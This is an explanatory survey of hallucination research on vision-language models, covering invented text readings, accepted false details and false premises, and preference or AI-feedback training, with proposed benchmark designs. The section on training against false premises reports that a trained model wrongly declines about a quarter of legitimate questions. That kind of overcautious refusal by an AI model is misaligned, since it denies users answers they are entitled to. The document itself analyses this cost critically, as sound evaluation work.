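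The team tested whether attention to the text prevents errors, since a correlation between layers doesn't show that it does. Their method, which requires no training, finds the layer that attends most to the text and mixes its output into the final layer with a weight of 10%. The table compares this method with two alternatives on TextHalu-Bench.

| Method | Mini-Monkey | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|
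| No change | 46.5 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on edited text | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 46.8 | 48.5 |
| Mixing in the layer that attends most to text | 50.6 | 53.8 |

Liu and colleagues considered most existing techniques against hallucination "not directly applicable" to text, so they designed the two alternatives themselves. Neither is a general method against hallucination, so the comparison can't show whether training against invented objects reduces invented readings. It does show that exposure to unusual text is not enough. The team made about 10,000 images in which a program had inserted, deleted or swapped characters, and fine-tuning on them produced a gain of only about one point. TextVQA scores fell by 0.4 and 0.5 points.

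The layer method also depends on how well the model already reads, since paying more attention to a sign helps little if the model can't make out its letters. LLaVA-NeXT, a weaker reader, gained only 0.6 points, from 27.9 to 28.5.

### SceneFaith measures the pull of the scene

Cheng and colleagues designed SceneFaith to distinguish guessing from ordinary misreading. For each of its 781 images, they altered the spelling of a common word and had an image generator place the altered string in a scene that suggests the usual word. A red rectangle marks the string. To check legibility, they required an AI model to read the string from a crop without the scene.

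The tested models received a plain instruction to read the marked text and return only that. An answer counts as exact if it matches the printed string, rewritten if it gives the usual spelling instead, and other if it does neither. All 15 models rewrote some clear targets, with rates from 8.5% for the best Gemini model to 58.5% for InternVL3-38B. The test was designed to elicit this error, so rewriting should be much rarer in everyday images.

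For four models, the team also replaced everything outside the rectangle with gray. The target's pixels stayed the same.

| Model | Exact | Rewritten | Other | Rewritten, scene grayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 29.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47.5% | 44.4% | 8.1% | 24.3% |

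Replacing the scene with gray reduced rewriting by 45% to 79%, and most of the recovered answers were exact, so the models could evidently make out many of the strings they had rewritten. But the gray also removed nearby text and clutter, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the scene's meaning.

A separate set of 150 image pairs comes closer. Each pair places an identical patch of text in the same position in two images. One scene supports the usual word, and the other presents the string as an identifier, such as a code that should be copied exactly. On average, the 11 models tested rewrote the text 11.2% of the time in the supporting scene and 6.9% in the identifier scene. GPT-5.2 had the largest difference, 17.3% against 7.3%. Nine of the 11 models rewrote more in the supporting scene, but the difference was clearly larger than chance for only five.

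The gray control, which has no scene, gave a less clear result on these pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct rewrote 8.0% of the targets in supporting scenes and 25.3% in the gray control. For the largest Qwen Instruct model, the rates were 16.7% and 36.7%. So the spelling alone can prompt some models to rewrite the target, and a scene can help by showing that the string is a code.

Blurring the target raised the average rewriting rate of the 15 models from 26% to 37%. With the scene grayed out, blur still clearly raised the rate in three of the four models tested. This fits the earlier formula, in which word probability has more influence when the letters are less legible.

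Longer reasoning did not make the models more faithful to the printed text. The "Thinking" versions of two smaller Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before answering, rewrote 17 to 18 points more than the ordinary versions. The largest Qwen model showed no such difference. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter "Thinking" version noted the printed string "uher", questioned it and answered "usher".

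SceneFaith also suggests that AI feedback on text can be wrong even when different labelers agree. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 of the images. Of these shared answers, 18 were wrong, and 16 of the 18 were rewrites. That error rate of 3.8% is low for such a difficult set, but adding a labeler didn't reduce the number of errors. Requiring a fourth model to agree removed 165 correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

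### Preference pairs made for text

Zou and colleagues trained models partly on text questions, using OPPO (oriented pickup preference optimization). Their starting point is that a model can attend to the right place and still misread it. In one example, a model's attention is centered on the bus number 727, but the model reads it as the more common 720.

The training set has 8,000 samples. Some are ready-made RLAIF-V pairs. For the rest, the team took TextVQA questions and used RLAIF-V's claim-checking method to choose a better and a worse answer. They then made two more versions of each image. One enlarges the region that the model attends to for the question, and the other buries the image in noise. In the notation used for DPO, the new part of the loss is

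$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\,s(y_w\text{, enlarged}) - s(y_w\text{, original})\,]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\,s(y_w\text{, original}) - s(y_w\text{, noisy})\,]\big)$$

The better answer $y_w$ is the same for every version of the image. For the bus, training makes "727" gain more probability when the digits are large than when they are small, and more when they are small than when noise hides them. OPPO compares "727" with "720" only in separate terms, the ordinary DPO term it keeps and another that gives extra weight to the words where the two answers differ. OPPO also limits, word by word, how far the model drifts from its starting point.

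Zou and colleagues compare OPPO with ordinary DPO and with mDPO and CHiP, two other methods that include image comparisons. KIE-HVQA, in the last column, is a test on damaged documents.

| Training | TextHalu-Bench, spotting | TextHalu-Bench, understanding | KIE-HVQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 33.2 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 20.3 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| mDPO | 21.2 | 34.3 | 27.8 |
| CHiP | 21.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 |
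| OPPO | 21.4 | 34.9 | 31.6 |

OPPO gained about two points on each part of TextHalu-Bench. CHiP gained slightly more on both, and ordinary DPO did as well as OPPO on understanding. The enlarged images therefore added little on this benchmark. This result also casts doubt on the idea that the model has the evidence but fails to use it. Enlarging an image improves reading, but it both gives the vision encoder more detail and shows the model where to look.

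The loss on KIE-HVQA is much larger than the gains. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, built from 400 images of identity cards, receipts and other documents with blurred or covered characters. A model must copy the characters that a person could recognize and leave a blank for each one that nobody could recognize. OPPO lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the other three methods by 14 to 16.

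Zou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the benchmark's long instructions, which suit very large models, and suggest that training made a 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at following them. Size alone can't explain the drop, since the model had scored 43.5 before training. He, Zhang and colleagues trained a model of the same size that beat GPT-4o on this benchmark by about 28 points. Their reward explicitly distinguished clear, partly obscured and unreadable characters, and they trained on documents like those in the test.

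The model may not have learned from the OPPO pairs when to leave a blank. TextVQA questions usually have a readable answer, so the preferred response would nearly always be a definite reading. The benchmark scores clear and damaged characters separately, which could help test this explanation. A drop on clear characters would point to worse reading or worse instruction-following, while a drop on damaged ones alone would suggest more guessing. Zou and colleagues report only overall accuracy and similarity to the right answer, and both fell.

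Models trained with OPPO improved on tests without text. The share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell from 40.4% to 14.9%, while coverage rose from 50.1% to 59.3%. But the training set also contained general RLAIF-V pairs, and there was no comparison with a model trained without the text questions, so the result can't show that practice in reading reduces invented objects. The layer method of Liu and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE's object questions from 85.9 to 86.7, which is a small hint that reading and invented objects are connected.

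Training on exact transcription has produced a larger gain. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 300 images of altered text, each in a clear and a blurred version. The share of exact answers rose from 67.9% to 81.9%, and reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the text raised it to 82.4%. The researchers knew the text in each image, so they needed no AI labeler. They note that the method still needs independent test data, and the gain may be specific to this kind of image. The one-point gain on TextHalu-Bench from training on 10,000 edited images is a reason for caution.

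### A test for invented readings

A useful test needs images whose exact text is known and a score that distinguishes between a model changing a word and refusing to answer. The following steps combine the strengths of the benchmarks above.

1. Prepare three kinds of string: correctly spelled words, the same words with one or two characters changed, and strings with no obvious correction, such as serial numbers. The correct words show whether training damaged ordinary reading.
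2. Use several kinds of change. SceneFaith's models rewrote 60% of the targets in which a lowercase "l" replaced an "i" or the reverse, but such letters are easy to confuse even without guessing. Swapping two neighboring letters leaves a more visible difference, and models rewrote 16% of those targets.
3. Vary the length of the words. In SceneFaith, rewriting rose from 14% for words of four or five letters to 45% for words of ten or more. In FaithC4, Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote up to 10% of short words and none longer than seven letters. The difference probably arises because FaithC4 shuffles all the inner letters, which distorts long words more, while SceneFaith usually makes a small change.
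4. Show each string in a scene that suggests the usual word, in a neutral scene and as a close crop. If the model reads the crop correctly but not the full image, the letters themselves were not the problem.
5. Add blurred versions, and have people read the crops to decide which characters are still legible. SceneFaith's blurred images lack a complete check of this kind, so some of their "rewrites" may be reasonable guesses at unreadable text.
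6. Ask for an exact copy, including any misspellings, with a question mark for each unreadable character. Keep the instruction short and identical before and after training, so that a change in instruction-following is less likely to look like a change in reading.
7. Sort the answers as in the table below, and report every category.

| Printed text | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| MMOTEL, all legible | MMOTEL | Exact |
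| MMOTEL, all legible | MOTEL | Rewritten |
| MMOTEL, all legible | MMOTFL | Other misreading |
| MMOTEL, all legible | ?????? | Unnecessary refusal |
| 4▢7, middle digit unreadable | 4?7 | Correct refusal |
| 4▢7, middle digit unreadable | 427 | Invention |
| 4▢7, middle digit unreadable | ??? | Unnecessary refusal of two digits |

The answer 427 counts as an invention even if the hidden digit is a 2, because the image doesn't support it. Without the correct-refusal category, a model that always guesses would score at least as well as one that reports that the digit is unreadable.

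The rewriting rate should also be reported with the exact rate. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct both rewrote 19.5% of SceneFaith's targets, but GPT-5.5 copied 78% exactly and the Qwen model only 62%. If training halves a model's rewrites but the exact rate stays the same, the model has replaced guesses with refusals or other misreadings.

If a model rewrites 26% of altered strings before training, the average in SceneFaith, a test needs about 550 altered strings to distinguish a five-point drop from chance at the 95% level, assuming the errors before and after training are independent. Different versions of the same string count as one, because a model that rewrites a word in one scene is likely to rewrite it in another.

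## Test for invented fine details

Lettering is fairly easy to check because the right answer is printed in the image. Other fine details, such as the pattern on a cushion, are harder because a free description can mention any of them, and someone has to verify each one. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues avoid this by putting a false detail in the question and recording whether the model accepts it. Accepting a false detail differs slightly from inventing one, but in both cases the model asserts something specific that the image doesn't support.

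### One wrong detail among correct ones

*FINER* has two benchmarks. FINER-CompreCap uses 560 COCO images in which people had annotated the objects, attributes and relations. FINER-DOCCI uses 5,000 other images. A language model extracted the details of those images from long human-written captions. For each true detail in either benchmark, a language model proposed four false substitutes. A vision-language model then flagged substitutes that might be in the image, and the team replaced them.

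In the earlier example of an item, the image contains a cat and a door frame but no pillar. The last three substitutes in the table are invented for illustration. The benchmark shuffles the order of the choices.

| Choices for "Can you see cat and door frame in this image?" | Choices for "Can you see cat and pillar in this image?" |
|---|---|
| Yes, I can see cat and door frame **(correct)** | Yes, I can see cat and pillar |
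| No, but I can see cat and pillar | No, but I can see cat and door frame **(correct)** |
| No, but I can see cat and staircase | No, but I can see cat and staircase |
| No, but I can see cat and bookshelf | No, but I can see cat and bookshelf |
| No, but I can see cat and fence | No, but I can see cat and fence |

The model sees the two questions separately, and paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers both correctly. The 4% score for guessing comes from picking one of five choices at random each time:

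$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{5} = 4\%$$

A slightly smarter guesser would notice that only one choice begins with "yes". If it picks that choice with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the "no" choices at random, its expected score is $p(1-p)/4$. The highest expected score is 6.25%, at $p = 1/2$, and a model that always says yes or always says no scores zero.

The choices also help the model, because the correct "no" describes what is really there. A user who asks about a pillar in ordinary conversation doesn't provide such choices.

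### Longer descriptions hide errors better

Before building the benchmarks, Xiao, Kim and colleagues tested how InternVL-3.5-14B, a recent open model, handles false descriptions at seven levels of detail. The shortest descriptions named one object, and longer ones added attributes and then relations. Each had one false detail, so the right answer was always "no". On images from FINER-CompreCap, the model rejected about 80% of the shortest descriptions but only about 20% of those at the three most detailed levels. On FINER-DOCCI, the rejection rate fell from about 58% to 15%.

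A model that checked each part separately would not behave this way. Suppose it noticed the false part 80% of the time and wrongly objected to each true part 5% of the time. With five true parts added, it would reject

$$1 - 0.2\times 0.95^5 \approx 85\%$$

of the false descriptions, slightly more than before. InternVL-3.5-14B probably judges whether a description fits the image overall, and a long description with one mistake fits quite well.

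The kind of false detail also changed with the length, and attributes and relations may be harder to check than objects. The benchmarks separate the effect of length from that of the kind of detail by varying one kind at a time. Paired accuracy fell slightly as questions named more objects, but more steeply as they named more attributes or relations. Length therefore matters most for attributes and relations, which object scores leave out.

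Another possible explanation is that the model just says yes to long questions. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers found that the model accepted false descriptions far more often than it rejected true ones. In questions about three objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 15 points lower when the false object came last than when it came first.

### Low scores for feedback-trained models

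The table gives paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap. The first four models were trained to reduce hallucination. RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF learned from human feedback, OPA-DPO from GPT-4V's corrections, and RLAIF-V from an open model's judgments. The others are general models for comparison.

| Model | Several objects | Several attributes | Several relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 62.2 | 39.6 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
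| RLHF-V 13B | 13.4 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 11.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| OPA-DPO 13B | 10.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 25.3 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.2 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| InternVL-3.5 14B | 74.5 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 58.2 |

The "what" questions include a false detail but ask about something else. For instance, an image shows a brown dog under a table, and the question is "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?" The choices are four pieces of furniture and a correction saying that the fur is brown, and only the correction counts as right. InternVL-3.5-14B scored 68.1% on attributes when asked whether they were present, but 21.8% when it had to correct a false attribute in a question about something else.

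Xiao, Kim and colleagues conclude from the low scores that reducing hallucinations on earlier tests does not directly carry over to FINER. That conclusion requires FINER scores for the models these four were trained from, which the paper doesn't give. For example, OmniLMM's 62.2% on objects after RLAIF-V training would be a large gain if it had scored 45% before training, but a decline if it had scored 70%.

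Differences between the base models could explain much of the table. Xiao, Kim and colleagues write that the base model strongly influences the results, and the three lowest-scoring methods started from older and weaker models. Several of those methods' scores are below 4%, so they probably reflect a preference for one answer more than an inability to see the details. Still, the table shows that a feedback-trained model can be very bad at noticing false details.

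### RLAIF-V before and after training

*FINER* does report scores on other tests for OmniLMM with and without RLAIF-V training. HallusionBench consists mostly of yes/no questions about ambiguous or misleading images. *HaloQuest* (2024) is a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations in free-form answers.

| Test | Form of answer | OmniLMM 12B | With RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, accuracy | Yes or no | 88.0 | 87.7 |
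| DASH, accuracy | Yes or no | 79.0 | 76.3 |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | Yes or no | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| NaturalBench, groups of questions all answered correctly | Fixed choices | 26.9 | 19.4 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | Free | 34.0 | 29.0 |
| HaloQuest, score | Free | 39.9 | 62.4 |

Results improved on both tests with free-form answers but got worse on four tests with fixed answers. Two other fixed-answer results, the overall scores on AMBER and on CRPE's relation questions, rose by half a point each.

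On MMHal-Bench, the change amounts to only about five of 96 questions, which could easily be chance. But the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 showed the same pattern more clearly. After RLAIF-V training, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 54.0% to 32.3%, and its POPE accuracy fell slightly, from 85.9% to 85.2%.

Many of HaloQuest's questions have false premises, which complicates the conclusion that the trained models write better answers but are no better at detecting false premises. Other questions are visually challenging, such as those that require counting, and a third group asks for something the image doesn't show. This last group is closest to the original problem of invented fine details, since the right response is to say that the image doesn't show the answer.

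Xiao, Kim and colleagues don't break down OmniLMM's HaloQuest scores by question type, but the percentages they give for other models fit a test of about 606 questions, of which 303 have a false premise, 182 are visually challenging and 121 lack sufficient context. On a test of that size, OmniLMM's gain of 22.5 points would be about 136 questions. That is more than the 121 questions that lack sufficient context, so the model must also have improved on at least one of the other two groups.

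False premises are the more likely source. When Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained four other models with their own method, scores on the visually challenging questions never rose, while scores on both other groups did. RLAIF-V is a different method, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, RLAIF-V probably made OmniLMM better at handling false premises in free answers, even though the model's yes/no answers did not improve.

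### Why free answers can improve alone

RLAIF-V compares free-form answers with each other, and a model can improve a free-form answer by leaving out a doubtful claim. It can't do that when answering a yes/no question. OmniLMM's feedback also came from its own yes/no answers, so there was little reason to expect training to improve them.

The way the pairs form also limits what the model can learn about false premises. Suppose a picture shows no car and the prompt is "What is the brand of the car?" If one sampled answer is "The car is a Toyota" and another is "The car is a Ford", the labeler rejects one claim in each, so the answers tie and produce no training pair. A useful pair needs at least one answer that says there is no car, and a model that always accepts the question's premise never gives that answer. Ordinary question sets also probably contain few questions with false premises.

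In an example that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Antidote*, a model trained with HACL, an earlier method against hallucination, correctly answered that there was no car in an image, but then named a brand when asked for the car's brand. They argue that most such methods work on the model's responses and overlook the question.

### Objects outside the usual vocabulary

OmniLMM's lower score on DASH matters because POPE covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) used 380 in *DASH*, including some that rarely appear in ordinary photo collections. For each kind, they searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model reported the object but a detector didn't find it. Using three models, they collected more than 950,000 such images and sorted them into over 19,000 clusters of similar pictures.

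Some of the mistakes follow familiar associations, as when one model detected a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of empty mountainsides. Others are harder to explain, such as mistaking colorful rubber boots for an apple and baobab trees for a sausage. Rare objects produced many more of the images that caused these mistakes than common ones, so a test limited to common objects will tend to miss the worst cases.

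The benchmark that came out of this search covers 70 kinds of object, with equal numbers of images with and without the object. Three newer open models correctly rejected absent objects about 96% of the time on POPE but only 49% of the time on this benchmark. The 49% figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because Augustin and colleagues kept only images that had fooled two strong models. They also rechecked 137 POPE images in which one model had supposedly reported an absent object, and found that 35 did contain the object and another 31 were unclear.

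OmniLMM's drop of 2.7 points, measured on more than 2,600 images, is slightly larger than chance would explain. Two versions of InternVL2.5 also did worse after MPO, a form of preference training developed mainly to improve reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.7% to 69.4% and the 26-billion-parameter model from 77.5% to 76.1%. Both still recognized nearly all the objects present, but they accepted more absent ones. MPO wasn't aimed at invented objects, so these results are only weak evidence about AI feedback that is, but they show that preference training doesn't automatically help.

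Accuracy on POPE and DASH can move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning PaliGemma, a small model, on images from the search raised its DASH accuracy from 56.4% to 68.0% but lowered its POPE accuracy from 87.2% to 86.4%.

### Questions that take an absent object for granted

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measured how much the wording of a question affects the answer. They asked four questions about each image. For a picture of a baseball game, for instance, they asked whether there was a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth question was, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" They chose plausible objects by calculating which ones most often appear with those in the picture.

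The table gives the share of correct answers for one set of about 3,000 images. For the last column, an AI judge decided whether the answer treated the absent object as real.

| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Plausible object absent | Plausible object absent but presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo 7B | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
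| InternVL3.5 8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

LLaVA correctly denied 54.6% of the plausible objects when asked directly. Even if all its successes in the last column came from those same images, in at least 48.3% of all images it accepted the false premise but correctly denied the object when asked directly. That is nearly nine in ten of the objects it correctly denied. For Qwen2.5-VL, the same calculation gives at least one in five.

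Newer models still have this weakness. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 258 COCO images, asking about absent objects that look like something in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. On average, the models recognized 97.4% of the real objects and correctly denied 77.8% of the look-alikes. When a question assumed the look-alike was present, for instance by asking where it was, they rejected the premise only 43.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for ordinary absent objects. The models therefore did much worse when visual resemblance and a false premise were combined than with either alone.

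Reasoning before answering made the problem worse. In the five models that Wang, Cui and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, the average rate of rejecting false premises about look-alikes fell from 60.9% to 40.2% with reasoning. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. Wang, Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra steps lead a model to treat weak visual cues as evidence for the object it was asked about. Qwen3.5-Plus was also used to choose the benchmark's pairs of objects, so its rank among the models may be misleading, but this doesn't explain the drop.

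### What training on false premises costs

Neither of these benchmarks includes RLAIF-V, but Khayatan and colleagues did test training that targets false premises. They adapted an approach from *Antidote*, in which an image generator produces a scene without an object usually found there, such as a speedboat with no bridge behind it. The model answers a question about the missing object twice, once normally and once with a hint that the object is absent. DPO then trains the model to prefer the answer it gave with the hint over the one it gave without it. The training also includes questions with true premises, because Wu and colleagues found that false ones alone made the model too cautious.

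The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B. "Antidote" is Khayatan and colleagues' reconstruction with retuned settings, and HalluVL-DPO is their new method, which uses more varied pairs. The last two rows come from CP-Bench, a test by Wu and colleagues that mixes true and false premises.

| Measure | Before | Antidote | HalluVL-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object ($\text{CHAIR}_S$) | 53.0% | 22.2% | 12.0% |
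| Plausible absent objects denied when asked directly | 58.5% | 53.9% | 76.5% |
| False premises rejected | 5.9% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| False premises rejected, CP-Bench | 0.5% | 78.5% | 71.2% |
| True premises accepted, CP-Bench | 100% | 70.5% | 75.5% |

With Antidote, the model invented fewer objects in descriptions and rejected far more false premises, yet it did slightly worse when asked directly whether a plausible object was present. These three skills don't have to improve together, even though all concern absent objects. Khayatan and colleagues saw something similar when they removed one type of training pair at a time. For most types, the loss was largest on tests with similarly structured questions. The exception was pairs with wrong attributes, whose removal lowered scores on every test.

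The last row shows the cost. After HalluVL-DPO training, the model wrongly challenged or declined about a quarter of the questions whose premises were true. If $f$ is the share of a user's questions that have a false premise, the change in overall accuracy is

$$70.7f - 24.5(1-f)$$

percentage points. This is positive only if $f$ is above about 26%. CP-Bench's questions were chosen to be difficult, so the cost in ordinary use may be smaller, and a false answer may do more harm than an unnecessary objection. But few users ask about absent things a quarter of the time. A method that reports only how many false premises a model rejects could make the model worse for most people.

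### Questions for a test of fine details

A small test can cover these cases with a few questions per image. The examples below use the earlier photograph of three black dogs sitting to the right of a blue bus marked 24. In these examples, the driver is visible but too small to show details.

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Are there three black dogs to the right of a blue bus? | Yes | Accepting a true description |
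| Are there three black dogs to the right of a red bus? | No, the bus is blue | Noticing one false detail among true ones |
| What number is on the blue bus? | 24 | Answering when the premise is true |
| What number is on the red bus? | The bus is blue, and its number is 24 | Correcting a false attribute |
| What is written on the bench? | There is no bench | Rejecting an absent object |
| What brand is the driver's watch? | The image doesn't show it | Declining to invent a detail |

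Each question needs a new conversation, because asking "Is there a bench?" first would make the model more cautious about the question on the writing. The answers should be free text, sorted by whether the model corrects the premise, accepts it or declines to answer. Declining is right for the watch but only partly right for the bench, because the user may still believe there is one. Declining to give the number on the blue bus is a failure, and a test without such questions would reward a model that declines everything.

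## Train on one kind of error at a time to see what carries over

RLAIF-V's feedback covers several kinds of error at once, so before-and-after scores can't show whether a gain on relations came from feedback on relations or carried over from feedback on objects. To separate the two, researchers have to train each copy of one model with feedback on a different kind of error, then test every copy on all the kinds.

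### One model, five training sets

In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with InternVL-3.5-8B. They divided FINER-Tuning's questions by type and trained four copies of the model, each on a single type (objects, attributes, relations or "what" questions). They trained a fifth copy on a mixture. Every copy trained on 160,000 examples.

The first four columns give paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap. RePOPE is POPE with its labeling mistakes corrected, and MMStar tests general ability.

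| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions | RePOPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| Objects only | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 | 93.5 | 67.9 |
| Attributes only | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 | 91.5 | 68.2 |
| Relations only | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 | 91.4 | 67.7 |
| "What" questions only | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 92.9 | 68.3 |
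| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

Object-only training raised the attribute score by 4.5 points, nearly as much as the 4.8 points from attribute-only training. It raised the relation score by 4.4 points, about a quarter of the 16.9 points from relation-only training. But the object score fell by 2.9 points after attribute-only training and by 5.0 points after relation-only training.

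The small differences in this table, such as the 0.3 points between object-only and attribute-only training, are not worth interpreting. With 1,669 pairs of attribute questions and 2,140 pairs of relation questions, chance can move the difference between two scores by about three points. Another table in the paper gives base scores for the same model that differ from these by up to two points. The paper also reports a single score for each training set, with no repeat runs. The gains of more than four points and the five-point loss are probably real.

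If the mixture contained equal numbers of each type, only about 40,000 of its examples concerned relations, yet it achieved 85% of the gain from 160,000 relation examples. Adding a missing kind of error to the training data may therefore not require many examples.

### A habit of rejecting false claims, or a familiar format?

Xiao, Kim and colleagues suggest that the training teaches the model a general pattern of rejecting false claims, which carries over to kinds of detail it has not trained on. But the object, attribute and relation examples also share five question templates, such as "Does this image contain…?", with answers that begin "Yes, this image contains" or "No, but this image contains". One of the five templates has the same wording as the benchmark. A model could improve on all three kinds of question by getting used to this format.

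The "what" questions partly test whether transfer depends on shared wording, because a language model wrote them freely instead of filling in the templates. Training on them raised the attribute score by 3.4 points and the relation score by 5.2, so at least some transfer doesn't need shared wording. Object-only training also raised accuracy on RePOPE, which uses plain yes/no answers. The experiment has no comparable outside test for attributes or relations, so part of the gain on those could come from the format.

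Neither explanation accounts for the losses on objects, since both predict gains everywhere. A likely cause is that the attribute and relation examples changed only a property or a relation, not the objects. A model trained on 160,000 questions about objects that were in the picture may learn to assume that any object mentioned in a question is present. If so, adding some questions about absent objects should prevent the loss.

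### Rejecting a claim and writing a description are different skills

FINER trains the model to accept or reject claims, while most AI feedback against invented objects works on descriptions that the model writes itself. The Antidote results and two others show that improving one of these skills does not always improve the other.

SENTINEL, a method by Peng and colleagues, gives feedback almost only on objects. It builds preference pairs from single sentences and uses two object detectors to check which objects are present. In Khayatan and colleagues' tests of LLaVA 1.5 7B, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.0% to 9.0% after this training. The model rejected only 4.8% of questions that assumed an absent object, down from 5.9%. But when asked directly whether a plausible absent object was present, it correctly said no 65.4% of the time, up from 58.5%.

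FINER's mixture had the opposite effect: it raised InternVL-3.5-8B's relation score by 14.3 points, but the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell only from 49.9% to 47.0%, with coverage unchanged at about 61%. We therefore can't tell from the single-type results whether descriptions with fewer invented objects also have more accurate colors or positions. Those results also depend on unusually good labels, because the true details came from captions written by people. An AI labeler that looks at the image would make more mistakes, especially on relations.

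### FGAIF takes away one reward at a time

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, worked with descriptions and with real AI feedback. They built the feedback for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA as follows:

1. The model describes COCO images in detail, and a program splits each description into parts of sentences.
2. ChatGPT lists the separate facts in each part under three headings. For "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it", the objects are a couch and a cat, the attributes are red and velvet, and the relation is that the cat is lying on the couch.
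3. LLaVA 1.5 checks each fact against the image. A part gets an object, attribute or relation error label if any fact under that heading fails.
4. Three reward models learn to predict these labels, one for each heading, from 3,500 examples.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the original model on 14,000 examples, with a reward at the end of each part.

The reward for a part of a sentence is

$$\text{reward} = -\,(w_{\text{obj}}\,r_{\text{obj}} + w_{\text{att}}\,r_{\text{att}} + w_{\text{rel}}\,r_{\text{rel}})$$

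where each $r$ is a reward model's verdict on one kind of error and each $w$ sets how much that verdict counts. Jing and Du repeated the training with one reward model missing, and with a single combined reward model in place of the three. FaithScore, in the third column, measures the share of all facts in a description that are right.

| Version | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ (lower is better) | FaithScore | POPE, F1 | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination |
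|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 3.9 | 91.2 | 83.4 | 3.09 | 36% |
| No object reward | 4.7 | 89.9 | 81.5 | 2.31 | 56% |
| No attribute reward | 4.1 | 90.3 | 82.4 | 2.56 | 45% |
| No relation reward | 4.2 | 90.3 | 82.6 | 2.64 | 44% |
| One combined reward | 4.7 | 89.5 | 81.4 | 2.41 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 89.1 | 81.0 | 1.76 | 67% |

Without the attribute or relation reward, the rate of invented objects, measured by CHAIR, hardly changed, but the MMHal-Bench score fell by about half a point. CHAIR alone would have made these two rewards look nearly useless. Without the object reward, CHAIR nearly returned to its level before reinforcement learning, so feedback on attributes and relations did little to prevent invented objects. FINER's results suggest the same.

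The object reward seems to have helped beyond questions about absent objects. Removing it lowered the MMHal-Bench score by 0.78 points, but only 12 of the 96 questions ask about absent objects. The full version averaged 3.58 on those 12, so even if all of them had dropped to zero, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.45. The rest of the drop must come from other questions. That could be transfer to other kinds of error, but answers to those questions can also contain invented objects. Some of the drop could also be chance. If the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of about 2, two equally good versions can differ by nearly 0.6.

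Jing and Du give scores by class of question only for the full version:

| Model | Absent objects | Attributes and counting | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B (human feedback) | 1.83 | 2.42 | 2.25 |
| FGAIF 7B | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.33 |

All three classes improved, as expected when the feedback covers all three. The paper reports only overall MMHal-Bench scores for the versions with a reward missing, so we don't know whether removing the attribute reward hurt attribute questions in particular.

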